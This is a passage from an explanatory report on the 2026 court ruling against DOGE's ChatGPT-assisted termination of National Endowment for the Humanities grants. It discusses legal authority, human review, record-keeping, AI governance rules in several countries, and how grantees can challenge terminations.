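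McDonald nevertheless testified that he "was the final decider". He could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and ended others, including why it had spared one for 200 new entries in an online encyclopedia of Virginia. McMahon concluded that the documents contradicted McDonald's claim and that he had been powerless. His version has some merit, because he could have refused to lend his name, and legally a refusal should have stopped the terminations. But agreeing to a decision others have already made is different from making it, and Fox's message implied that DOGE would go ahead without him.

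Fox and Cavanaugh therefore did decide, as Fox maintained, but it is unclear how much ChatGPT influenced them. The government could not show that Fox had ever rejected one of ChatGPT's flags. If just 1% of the roughly 700 flags were wrong by Fox's own broad definition, a careful reader would have found about seven errors.

The two men accepted ChatGPT's answers when they supported termination and mostly disregarded them when they did not, so automation bias does not fully explain their decisions. A warning about trusting chatbots too much would probably have changed little.

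### Why DOGE's decision was unlawful

An official acts *ultra vires* by doing something without legal authority. Courts rarely uphold claims that an official has done this. The plaintiffs had to show that no law barred the court from hearing their claim, that they had no adequate alternative way to challenge DOGE's conduct, and that DOGE had plainly exceeded its authority.

McMahon reasoned that Congress gave the power over humanities grants to the chairperson, not to DOGE. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", and the executive orders gave DOGE's teams only an advisory role. Even if the orders had tried to give DOGE the power to end grants, they could not have done so, because a president cannot create legal authority that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. McMahon relied on a 1952 ruling that stopped President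 Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and concluded that the decisions had no legal effect because DOGE had made them.

The outcome depended heavily on evidence about who did what. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained DOGE's emails and testimony, McMahon found that they had not shown they were likely to win on this claim.

This holding would not stop an authorized official from using the same tool. If McDonald had run Fox's prompt himself and chosen the same grants, DOGE's lack of authority would not have mattered. The terminations would still have faced other legal obstacles, including the humanities statute's limits and the court's separate rulings on free speech and equality. The holding probably doesn't help the veterans' department's contractors much, because the department's contracting officers have the authority to end contracts.

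It would be harder to tell who was in charge if an agency head signed whatever list an adviser provided and never objected. McDonald made it easy by writing in an email that the decision was DOGE's. A more compliant chairman might have left no such email, even if he had read less.

### "The Government's chosen instrument"

The government also argued that if the classifications discriminated by viewpoint, ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible. McMahon compared this argument to "The devil made me do it", the excuse used by a character the comedian Flip Wilson played.

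DOGE had chosen ChatGPT, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Judge McMahon held that ChatGPT was therefore "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the law could not treat it and the government as separate actors. ChatGPT's classifications counted as the government's own, so the plaintiffs could use its rationales as evidence of why the government had ended their grants. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

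Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, thinks the main lesson is that "LLMs are tools". In his view, agencies can still use language models to review research, test arguments or draft analyses, as long as responsible officials can check the work. That seems sensible, but the court did not have to decide which uses would be acceptable.

The ruling leaves more doubt about tools that an agency buys ready-made. A vendor might write the prompt and choose the search terms without showing them to anyone in the government. A court would probably still hold the agency responsible for the terminations, because it selected the tool and acted on the output. But proving that the agency meant to punish a viewpoint could be much harder if no official knew what the tool was set to flag. An agency might then be better protected if it knew less about its own software, which would be a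 bad incentive.

It is also unclear what would have happened if staff had seriously reviewed the flags, for example by rejecting a third of them and writing their own reasons for the rest. ChatGPT's rationales would then be weaker evidence of why the grants ended, but the staff's reasons would clearly be the government's. If the staff had applied an unconstitutional criterion, careful review would not have made it lawful.

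Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) suggests the decision may provide a framework for challenging similar terminations at other agencies. But other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling. The case is now before the federal appeals court in New York, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

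### Blaming the wrong person, or nobody

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and those who built it.

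Green describes a case in Detroit in which police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to use a system with that error rate.

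The humanities case fits less well. McDonald's name was on decisions that other people had made, and recipients had his email address for their complaints. But he was the head of the agency rather than a junior operator, and the court did not blame him. Fox operated the tool, but he also wrote the prompt and chose what to do with the answers, so holding him responsible is fair. The people above Fox may have escaped attention. Cavanaugh testified that Steve Davis, a DOGE official he described as "effectively" his manager, had hired him to lead the small agencies team.

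Dan Davies, who writes about economics and management, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule or process makes the decision, so nobody seems responsible and complaints never reach anyone who could change it. Michigan's unemployment system is the clearest example among these cases, because it made fraud findings automatically and the employees who later answered the phone had not made the decision.

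At the humanities endowment, the confusion about who decided came more from how people were organized than from the software. The agency's staff said DOGE had canceled the grants, the government's lawyers said DOGE only gave advice, and McDonald said he had decided. A recipient who asked each of them would have had trouble finding anyone to persuade. Although the government's lawyers denied that DOGE had made the decisions, DOGE wanted political credit for them and posted on social media in May 2025 that the canceled grants had saved $163 million.

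### What a real review requires

A reviewer needs enough time, the relevant information, the expertise to understand it and the power to refuse. The people who reviewed the humanities grants each lacked at least one of these.

| Reviewers | Time | Information | Expertise | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection teams | Minutes per family | The caller's report and the family's records | Social workers and a supervisor | Yes |
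| Fox and Cavanaugh | Three weeks for about 1,500 grants | Short descriptions | None in grants or the humanities | In practice, but not in law |
| McDonald | About two weeks, under pressure | Lists and rationales, but not who or what wrote them | Led the agency and could ask its staff | In law, but not in practice |

A good review can be quick, since the child protection teams had only minutes. One member looked up records while another took notes, and all knew what kind of information to look for. A short deadline does more harm when the reviewer must first find the documents or learn the subject. Officials at the veterans' department had only hours for much of their review, while San Francisco's departments had about a year.

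Agencies can also arrange the work so that people are less likely to defer to a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers form their own opinion before they see the tool's answer, have a manageable workload, and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree. At HUD, requiring the same paperwork to keep a rule as to delete it would have removed one reason to accept the tool's answer.

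*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes tracking how often each official overrules the tool, because an official who never does may not be reviewing anything. This is a useful warning sign, but the right rate depends on how often the tool is wrong. On the list of 140 grants, a careful reviewer should reject about 95. If the tool were right 98 percent of the time, the same reviewer would reject only about three. Agencies could also add a few flags they know are wrong to each list and check whether reviewers catch them.

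Human review helps only if the official with legal authority can take any item off the list without permission from whoever produced it. Under that rule, McDonald's email would have saved some of the humanities grants.

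## What records are kept, and what rules require before use

Checking whether a reviewer actually reviewed anything requires records made at the time. In the humanities case, the government's first account of its decision did not mention the software.

### Twenty-seven documents for 1,400 grants

When someone challenges a federal decision in court, the judge normally works from the administrative record, which is supposed to contain everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The agency compiles this record itself, and judges usually trust it to be complete because they presume that officials have done their jobs properly. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the kinds of conduct since January 2025 that have led courts to withhold that trust.

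The government initially produced 27 documents, all from the National Endowment for the Humanities, to explain its termination of more than 1,400 grants. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, puts the number of documents at 23.) None of the documents set out the criteria for choosing grants, showed who had applied those criteria, or mentioned a keyword search or a chatbot.

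In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete. She ordered the government to add material from DOGE, the White House budget office and the General Services Administration, the agency that formally employed Fox and Cavanaugh. One missing item was the main working document for the review, a shared spreadsheet that people at several agencies could edit.

The government handed over about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. These documents and testimony later that month revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The government withheld another 96 documents, claiming legal privilege, but McMahon rejected every ground it gave. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she found that officials who were not lawyers had used the messages to coordinate work between agencies, not to seek legal advice. After further delay, she wrote "Produce the documents now"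 on one of the plaintiffs' filings.

She concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had wrongly told the court that the first record was complete. Her findings don't prove that anyone meant to hide the use of ChatGPT. Even McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman and general counsel, did not know about the chatbot. The people who did know worked for another agency and kept the files there. When an outside team runs the tool, the agency that has to defend the decision may not have evidence of how the team made it.

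### Why a court needs the real reasons

A judge reviewing a termination under ordinary administrative law decides whether the agency looked at the relevant facts and gave a reason that supports what it did, not whether the grant was worth keeping. The government's lawyers can't supply a better reason afterward, so the judge can't do this review without the agency's original reason.

ChatGPT's answer shows that the classification had no sensible connection to the project, a history of plastics in American cities. A judge with only the termination notice might have seen an ordinary policy choice.

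McMahon relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The evidence showed that officials had contrived the explanation. The Supreme Court wrote that judicial review would be an "empty ritual" if courts accepted contrived reasons.

### Messages set to disappear

Some of the evidence about the humanities grants may be gone. In February 2026 the plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalize the government because McDonald, Cavanaugh and Fox had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McDonald testified that he set his messages to disappear after "a matter of days", according to the Clearinghouse's summary of the companion case. Cavanaugh prepared weekly "deletions scorecards" of terminated grants and sent them to DOGE's leaders on Signal.

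ACLS accused the men of violating the Federal Records Act. Under that law, an official who uses an unofficial messaging account for government business must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days.

McMahon denied the request in May 2026. She assumed for the sake of argument that the government should have kept the messages and could not recover them. But the plaintiffs had won without them, so the loss had not hurt their case. They also had not shown that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of court. Fox testified that the team used Signal "to coordinate where we were" and did its real work by email or on government phones. Cavanaugh said he had first forwarded the updates from his government email, which preserved copies.

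She still thought the government's handling of records deserved criticism, but she did not need to decide whether anyone had broken the Federal Records Act. Her first reason also depends on the plaintiffs' victory. The government appealed in July 2026. If the appeals court sends the case back for a trial, the missing messages could matter again.

### An audit trail for one flag

An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct how someone reached a decision. The audit trail for a flagged grant or contract needs nine items. Most survive in the humanities case, and about half survive in the veterans' department case.

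| What to keep for each item | Humanities grants | Veterans' department contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion and its author | Fox's question, with no definition of DEI | In Lavingia's published prompts |
| The exact text the tool received | In Fox's spreadsheet | Code shows the cut-off, but the text is not public |
| Model and version | ChatGPT, version unclear | Older OpenAI models |
| The prompt | In Fox's spreadsheet | Published |
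| The raw output | In Fox's spreadsheet | Leaked, possibly from an early run |
| The reviewer | Known from testimony | Mostly unknown |
| Changes the reviewer made | None evident | Unknown |
| The reason for the final decision | A rationale for DEI flags, little for the rest | Not public |
| Time spent on the item | No known record | Only deadlines for whole batches |

Suppose the agency in the earlier example had kept such a record for the university's arsenic grant. The record would include the agency's definition of "equity-related", the name of the official who wrote it, the two sentences the tool received, the name of the model, and the full prompt and answer. The answer might be "yes" because of the phrase "underserved counties". The record might then show that a program officer opened the application at 10:05, changed the answer to "no" at 10:20, and wrote that the project tests drinking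 water and selects wells by geology. An outsider could check each step without relying on anyone's memory.

The agency has to save the raw output because it may be impossible to reproduce. A model can answer the same prompt differently the next day, and the company that runs it may withdraw it within a year or two. The agency also needs to save the exact input. An auditor with the complete contract for the ceiling lifts would not understand the model's mistake without knowing how little of the contract it had received. For a keyword search, the agency needs to save a dated copy of the word list, especially if the list is constantly changing, as staff say it is at NIH.

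Keeping the tool's output separate from the final list lets an outsider measure what the reviewer contributed. The plaintiffs could challenge Fox's claim that he had edited every rationale only because both ChatGPT's answers and the later spreadsheets survived. Nobody can similarly check his claim that he read every description, because nothing recorded how long he spent on them. Review software could log that time automatically.

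The agency should keep the same machine records for items the tool did not flag, so that someone can later check them for misses.

Storing these records would cost almost nothing. If the veterans' department had saved the first 10,000 characters of all 76,000 contracts, the text would total about 760 million characters, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reviewers' time and legal risk are larger obstacles. A detailed record protects an agency that decided carefully but gives plaintiffs evidence against one that did not, so the agencies with the weakest process have the least reason to keep detailed records.

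No agency released either set of records to comply with a disclosure rule. The humanities records came out through a lawsuit. After the plaintiffs posted videos of the depositions on YouTube, the government tried to limit their spread. McMahon briefly had the plaintiffs take the videos down, but in March 2026 she allowed the videos back online, partly because they concerned the official conduct of public officials.

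The veterans' department had not disclosed that AI helped choose contracts, GIJN notes. At the only all-staff DOGE meeting he attended, Lavingia asked Musk for permission to post the code, according to emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care*. A source gave reporters the list of flagged contracts (ProPublica's *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program*). As a result, the public knows a lot about the software but very little about the people who used its output. Many employees told ProPublica that even they could not see who made the final decision to end a particular contract.

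### The American rule on "high-impact" AI

The main federal rule on what agencies must do before using AI is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, says the areas covered include civil rights, health, and access to education, housing, jobs and other programs.

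An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor the system and give people a real opportunity to intervene (Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). The OMB memo also calls for human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people harmed by a decision.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements but must make the waiver public. Agencies must shut off any system that does not comply and has no waiver (*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). They had 365 days to document that they were following the rules (JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*), which made the deadline 3 April 2026.

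Fox and Lavingia ran the two best-documented tools in March 2025, shortly before OMB issued the memo, and Fox sent most of the termination notices the day before it came out. However, a Biden-era memo with similar requirements formally remained in force until then, so testing before use was not a new idea.

A quick test would probably have exposed a serious problem with Fox's prompt. ChatGPT flagged a project honoring Chinese American veterans but not one about veterans in a West Texas community, and the reason it generated for not flagging the second was that the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon treated the pair as evidence of racial discrimination. In an afternoon, someone could have taken twenty descriptions, changed only the ethnic group in each, and checked whether the answers changed. Fox answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether he had done anything to keep ChatGPT's interpretation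 of DEI from discriminating by race.

It is less clear that M-25-21 would require such a test for a tool that sorts grants. Its definition of high-impact AI covers effects on organizations as well as individuals, so ending a museum's grant could count as affecting its access to a federal program. But the tool's output must also be a "principal basis" for the decision, which is harder to determine. An agency that accepted Fox's view of ChatGPT as an intermediary step could conclude that the tool was not high-impact and skip the testing. An agency that trusts its human reviewers too much would therefore also be likely to exempt itself from the rules meant to protect people from weak review.

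Contracts fit the definition of high-impact less clearly. A company that loses a contract to run training classes has lost a customer, which is hard to describe as an effect on its rights. A contract to maintain patient lifts does affect safety, but nobody can tell which contracts do until someone has sorted them. It is reasonable to read the definition as covering a tool run across all of a hospital system's contracts, because some of them protect patients, but the memo leaves that judgment to the agency.

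The memo also covers only AI, and federal guidance has generally excluded software that just follows rules people wrote. A plain keyword search would therefore not be covered, however many grants it flagged. It is still unclear whether NIH's text scan uses AI, so the memo may not apply to it.

### Public inventories and federal records

A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law also require agencies to publish lists of the ways they use AI. Agencies can report some uses in a consolidated list, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a separate entry for every high-impact use.

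The health department disclosed its two Palantir tools in its 2025 inventory. Outsiders can learn from such an entry that a tool exists, who supplied it and what it is for. That is enough to start asking questions, but not to judge how often the tool is wrong.

HUD's tool for checking grant recipients' invoices shows how the inventory system can fail. A week before the planned launch, Bracken found no matching entry in either of the department's lists. A source at HUD said the department was updating them. That may be true, and an annual list will always miss some new projects. But a recipient who relied on the inventory would have had no warning, even though HUD had been changing its grant agreements since January to prepare for the tool. Contracting documents were more informative, describing HUD's plans for a unified grants system, for which Palantir had a $500,000 contract.

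It is unclear how many grant- or contract-sorting tools agencies had classified as high-impact by the April 2026 deadline, or whether any had received a waiver.

Federal records law applies more widely, because it does not depend on whether a tool uses AI or whom the tool affects, and it covers contracts as clearly as benefits. Agencies must document their decisions and keep the documents, which should include any prompt used to select grants for termination and the answers it produced. But the law was written for letters and memos. It does not specifically require agencies to record a model's version or how long a reviewer spent, and an official can comply with much of it and still leave a decision impossible to reconstruct.

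The government has argued that the DOGE Service's records are presidential records, which a separate law shields from public records requests for years after a president leaves office. Fox and Cavanaugh were on another agency's payroll, which made their files easier to obtain.

### Rules in Europe, Canada and Australia

Other governments have written their rules mainly with individuals in mind. Whether a rule covers a grant or a contract often depends on a single word in its definition.

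| Rule | Individual benefits | Grants to organizations | Contracts | Simple keyword search or fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Yes | Probably, if the output is a principal basis | Unclear | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Generally not | Generally not | Probably not |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Australia's privacy disclosure rule | Yes, from 10 December 2026 | Only if it uses personal information and affects an individual | Same as for grants | Yes |

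The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A public body that uses such a system will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, register it, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An amendment in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August of that year to 2 December 2027.

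The benefits provision applies only to "natural persons" (human beings), so it would mostly not cover a European version of the humanities review. Even a fellowship for an individual writer is hard to describe as an essential benefit. The act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was software of that kind, so Robodebt might not have counted as AI under the act, even though it was one of the most damaging systems in this field.

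Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, covers technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgment, including systems built from simple rules. A department can't avoid the directive just by having a person approve the results. Before launching a system, the department must fill in a standard questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system from level I to level IV, and publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside peer review and, at the top two levels, a final decision by a human. The department must also test for bias, explain its decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

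The directive applies to decisions about "clients", which include businesses as well as individuals. An organization whose grant is under review would probably qualify. The argument is weaker for a contractor, which sells something to the government rather than receiving a service from it. Of these four rules, Canada's would have slowed the humanities review the most, because Fox would have needed a published assessment before sending any descriptions to ChatGPT. But it is only an internal government policy, and a department that rates its own system has an incentive to choose answers that understate the system's impact.

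Australia has had the strongest reason to write new rules but has moved slowly. In 2023, the Robodebt inquiry recommended that Parliament create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies explain their systems in plain language and let independent experts examine the underlying rules, and suggested a body to audit the systems. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024. Its revised AI policy, in force since December 2025, calls for impact assessments.

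A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organizations, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, using personal information. The rule applies to any computer program, so it would cover a system like Robodebt. But it requires only a general description, so someone who received a false debt could learn that a computer had been involved in decisions of that type but would have to find out elsewhere that it had divided a year's income by 26.

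## How the people affected can challenge a termination

A person who loses public money needs to learn the reason and then reach somebody who can restore the payments. In the United States, people on benefits have the strongest rights to do both, while people who used a canceled program have almost no such rights.

| | Notice | Hearing before the money stops | Where to challenge it | What a winner usually gets |
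|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit recipient | Yes, with reasons | Often, especially if the benefit depends on need | Agency hearing, then a court | Payments restored, with back pay |
| Grantee | Yes, with reasons | Rarely | The agency, then one of two federal courts | Termination canceled, or money, depending on the court |
| Contractor | Yes, but the government need not show fault | No | Contracting officer, then an appeals board or court | Costs and profit on work already done |
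| Program's users | None | No | Usually nowhere | Usually nothing |

### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before cutting them off. They could object in writing, but a hearing came only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional. By law, anyone who qualified was entitled to the benefits, so the Court treated them as a form of property, which the government can't take away without due process. Before it stopped paying, the city had to give its reasons, let the recipient appear in person and question witnesses, and have someone other than the original decision-maker rule on the evidence.

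The Court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. George Eldridge could see his file and respond in writing before his payments ended, but he could get a full hearing only afterward. The Court decided that this was enough and set out a test that judges still use. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost of that safeguard to the government.

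Eldridge lost because eligibility for disability benefits does not depend on financial need and because the Court trusted medical records more than the evidence in welfare cases. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

The test resembles a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose an agency plans to cut off 1,000 people flagged by a data match, and phoning them all first would cost $50,000, or $50 each. If the calls would prevent 100 wrongful cut-offs that each cost a family $2,000, they would save families $200,000, and the case for requiring them is strong. If they would prevent only ten, they would save families $20,000, which is less than the calls cost. Neither the agency nor a judge can do this calculation if the agency has never measured its tool's errors.

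Even when figures are available, people can disagree about which ones matter. In *Mathews*, the parties' estimates of how often officials reversed disability decisions ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those that people had appealed at a late stage. Relying on the low figure means assuming that everyone who did not appeal was correctly cut off. That is a poor assumption for a system like Michigan's, where many people never saw the questionnaire.

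### Idaho's secret formula

A hearing is of little use to people who can't find out how the agency reached its number. When Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, it refused to disclose its formula, which it called a trade secret. The people affected sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state hand the formula over. They learned from the disclosure that the state had thrown out most of the data behind the formula.

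In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the cuts, because Idaho's notices had not properly explained them. The next year the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula itself violated due process because it was too unreliable to set anyone's budget. In a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a new formula.

The case covered about 4,000 people, and it probably had to be a group case. An individual appeal could raise one person's budget, but only experts who had the whole formula and its data could show that it was unreliable for everybody. In Arkansas, too, ordinary appeals never exposed the coding errors.

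### Seven years to compensation in Michigan

Restoring a benefit does not compensate people for harm they suffered without it, such as being unable to pay rent. People generally can't sue a state for damages in federal court, so Michigan unemployment claimants sued under the state's constitution. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the state had seized after falsely finding that he committed fraud, filed a class action in 2015.

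The state argued that he had sued too late and that its constitution gave him no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019, holding that the deadline ran from when the state took the money. In July 2022 a divided court held that he could seek damages under the state constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million. The 2022 ruling does not bind other states, many of which do not allow such claims.

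### What a termination notice gives a grantee

Grantees have weaker protection because courts have mostly been unwilling to treat a grant as property, the way the Supreme Court treated welfare in *Goldberg*. Their rights come mainly from the federal government's general grant regulations, which require an agency to give written notice of its reasons and the date the termination takes effect. The agency must also have written procedures for objections and appeals.

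The regulations guarantee recipients a chance to object when an agency ends a grant for noncompliance with its terms, but they do not clearly do so when the agency says only that its priorities have changed. A recipient accused of misusing money may therefore have a stronger right to respond than one who did nothing wrong. The humanities notices gave both reasons, so recipients could argue that the accusation of noncompliance entitled them to object.

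The National Endowment for the Arts offered an appeal when it ended grants in May 2025. Recipients had seven calendar days to email documents showing that their project fitted one of the agency's new priorities, according to The Alliance, a media arts group. A recipient who wanted to argue instead that the agency had misread the old application, or had no power to end the grant, would have had to go to court.

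### Two courts

The main legal dispute over grant terminations has been which court should hear the cases. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, people who say the federal government broke a contract with them must generally sue in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but usually can't order an agency to reinstate a grant. A federal district court can cancel an unlawful decision. The government argues that grants are contracts, so every suit over a terminated grant belongs in the Court of Federal Claims.

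The Supreme Court has partly agreed, in two emergency orders. On 4 April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, it voted 5–4 to suspend a district judge's order that required the government to keep paying teacher-training grants. The majority thought the order probably enforced a contractual obligation to pay, which a district court could not do under the law usually used to challenge agencies' actions.

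The second order concerned medical research. In June 2025 a district judge declared hundreds of NIH terminations "void and illegal", as Waldman reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (2025). When the Supreme Court considered the ruling that August, four justices would have let all of it stand and four would have suspended all of it. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the outcome, thought the district court could probably strike down the agency's internal guidance on which grants to end, but not the resulting terminations. Researchers would have to seek their money in the other court.

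They generally can't do both at once, because another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the plaintiff has a suit based on the same facts pending elsewhere. Barrett acknowledged that plaintiffs might have to proceed "sequentially rather than simultaneously".

McMahon held that the humanities case was in the right court because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, rather than on the terms of their grants, and asked her to cancel the terminations, not to order payment. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a free speech claim of this kind. She reasoned that if the case had to go there, as the government argued, no court could have ruled on whether the terminations were constitutional.

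Because of this distinction, a grantee who can show that officials set out to punish a viewpoint has a clearer route into district court than one whose grant a tool flagged by mistake. The most obvious objection to ChatGPT's answer on the High Point Museum's heating system is that it was irrational. Irrationality is a claim under ordinary administrative law, and one group of humanities plaintiffs conceded that the Supreme Court's orders appeared to keep such claims out of district court.

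The museum could still sue for breach of contract, although judges on the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about whether grants count as contracts. The termination clause that NIH now puts in its awards will make breach harder to prove.

### "Some reasons upon which the government may not rely"

The government mainly answered free-speech claims by arguing that it does not have to fund every view. It relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) allowed the government to stop federally funded family-planning projects from promoting abortion, and *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983) allowed Congress to deny a tax break for lobbying. In both cases, people remained free to speak with their own money.

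McMahon accepted the principle but rejected the comparison, because Congress had set the limits in both of those cases and had set no such limit on humanities grants. The law instead required the endowment to pay "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have "traditionally been underrepresented". DOGE had no authority over the grants, and it applied its own test to awards that the endowment had already made. McMahon also found that the grants paid for private speech, since the endowment's terms require recipients to state that their work does not necessarily represent the endowment's views.

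She relied instead on a 1972 case, *Perry v. Sindermann*. Under *Perry*, nobody has a right to a government benefit and officials can refuse one for many reasons, but there are "some reasons upon which the government may not rely", including dislike of what the recipient says.

It is hard to separate a viewpoint from a subject. Any humanities funder has to prefer some subjects to others, and the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" covers many subjects. ChatGPT flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", a reason that describes a subject rather than a viewpoint. McMahon answered that what matters is the viewpoint officials believe a project expresses. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a city demoted a police officer because it wrongly thought he supported a candidate for mayor, and the Supreme Court let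 him sue even though he had not been campaigning. Similarly, a termination can punish a grantee for a viewpoint even if only the government thinks the project expresses it.

This argument is convincing for the humanities grants, largely because DOGE was open about its aims. It announced on social media that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". An agency that said less and wrote a neutral-sounding list of priorities would be much harder to challenge successfully.

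McMahon found a second free speech violation, because officials had treated grants as suspect for having been awarded under President Biden. That finding matters for the roughly 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI.

### Race, sex and religion as search terms

The Constitution also requires the federal government to treat people equally. When the government classifies people by race, religion or national origin, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires it to show that the classification serves a compelling purpose and closely fits that purpose. Very few classifications pass. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat easier to meet.

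McMahon found that DOGE had used all of these traits to select grants, first through Fox's keywords and then through ChatGPT. In hundreds of cases, she wrote, ChatGPT's rationale showed that it had flagged a project solely because of a group the project concerned. For example, DOGE terminated a grant for a translation of the French Renaissance poet Anne de Graville because of her influence on "literary and social women's movements". The list of grants to keep included work on Victorian poets, a German theologian and an Italian composer, but apparently nothing on Indigenous Americans.

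The government replied that it had not classified anyone by a protected trait and so needed only a rational reason, such as rewarding merit or cutting waste. McMahon ruled that the terminations would fail even that test. Nobody had compared the projects' merit, and a study of the civil rights movement is not wasteful just because it concerns Black people.

This holding may be more vulnerable on appeal than the free speech holding. Equal protection concerns how the government treats people, but DOGE sorted projects by the people they were about, and a white historian can hold a grant to study a Black community. McMahon did not think this mattered, but an appeals court might want a fuller explanation of whom the classification harmed. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, presents equal protection as the question before the appeals court.

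### Four hundred days, and then a form

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026, 400 days after Fox sent most of the notices. She barred the government from enforcing the terminations, ordered it to rescind them and prohibited it from giving the money to anyone else, but she did not order it to pay anyone. A grantee whose award is active again can request money under the award's normal terms. If the agency refused, the grantee might have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims.

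In an earlier order, issued in July 2025, the judge suspended the terminations for a proposed class of grantees and stopped the endowment from awarding their money to others during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Without that order, there might have been little money left to pay them.

To have their grants reinstated, recipients had to fill in a form about their staff, budget and ability to finish the project, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), published on 17 June. The form was due within 30 days if possible, and by 30 November 2026 at the latest unless the recipient contacted the grants office. Recipients could not draw money until the endowment had issued a revised award, which it warned could take several months because it had limited staff. The endowment can refuse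 to reinstate a grant if the project has changed too much or if the organization no longer has qualified people to do it.

Recipients can claim for eligible work they did while the grant was terminated, which helps those who could afford to carry on. They get three months to restart and extra time to finish. A grant like Kadetsky's, due to end in April 2026, would run until about May 2028 if the endowment had reinstated it at the end of September.

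Grantees whose awards are restored get no compensation. The endowment restores only the unspent balance of the original award, as it explains in *Restarting Your Project*. The writer William Goldstein had already received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant for a biography of the AIDS activist Larry Kramer, so the most he can recover is the remaining $10,000, which was due in July 2025. In August 2026 McMahon also ordered the government to set aside 2.5 percent for the lawyers' possible fees, or $1,500 on an untouched $60,000 fellowship. The lawyers had asked for 15 percent.

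The order does not cover some losses. Lee Jasperse, who teaches at the University of Chicago, had won a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that depended on $30,000 from the endowment, and lost it when the funding ended. The endowment's *Award Reinstatement Instructions* exclude people whose awards were still pending or at the offer stage in April 2025 from applying for reinstatement.

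By late 2026, most grantees had the right to ask for the rest of their money, but the endowment does not seem to have published how many awards it has reinstated or how much it has paid.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The case was still pending in mid-November, and there appears to have been no decision as of 5 December. If the government wins, it could try to end the grants again, which is a risk for a museum deciding whether to hire people for a project the endowment has just restored.

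### Other appeals in 2026

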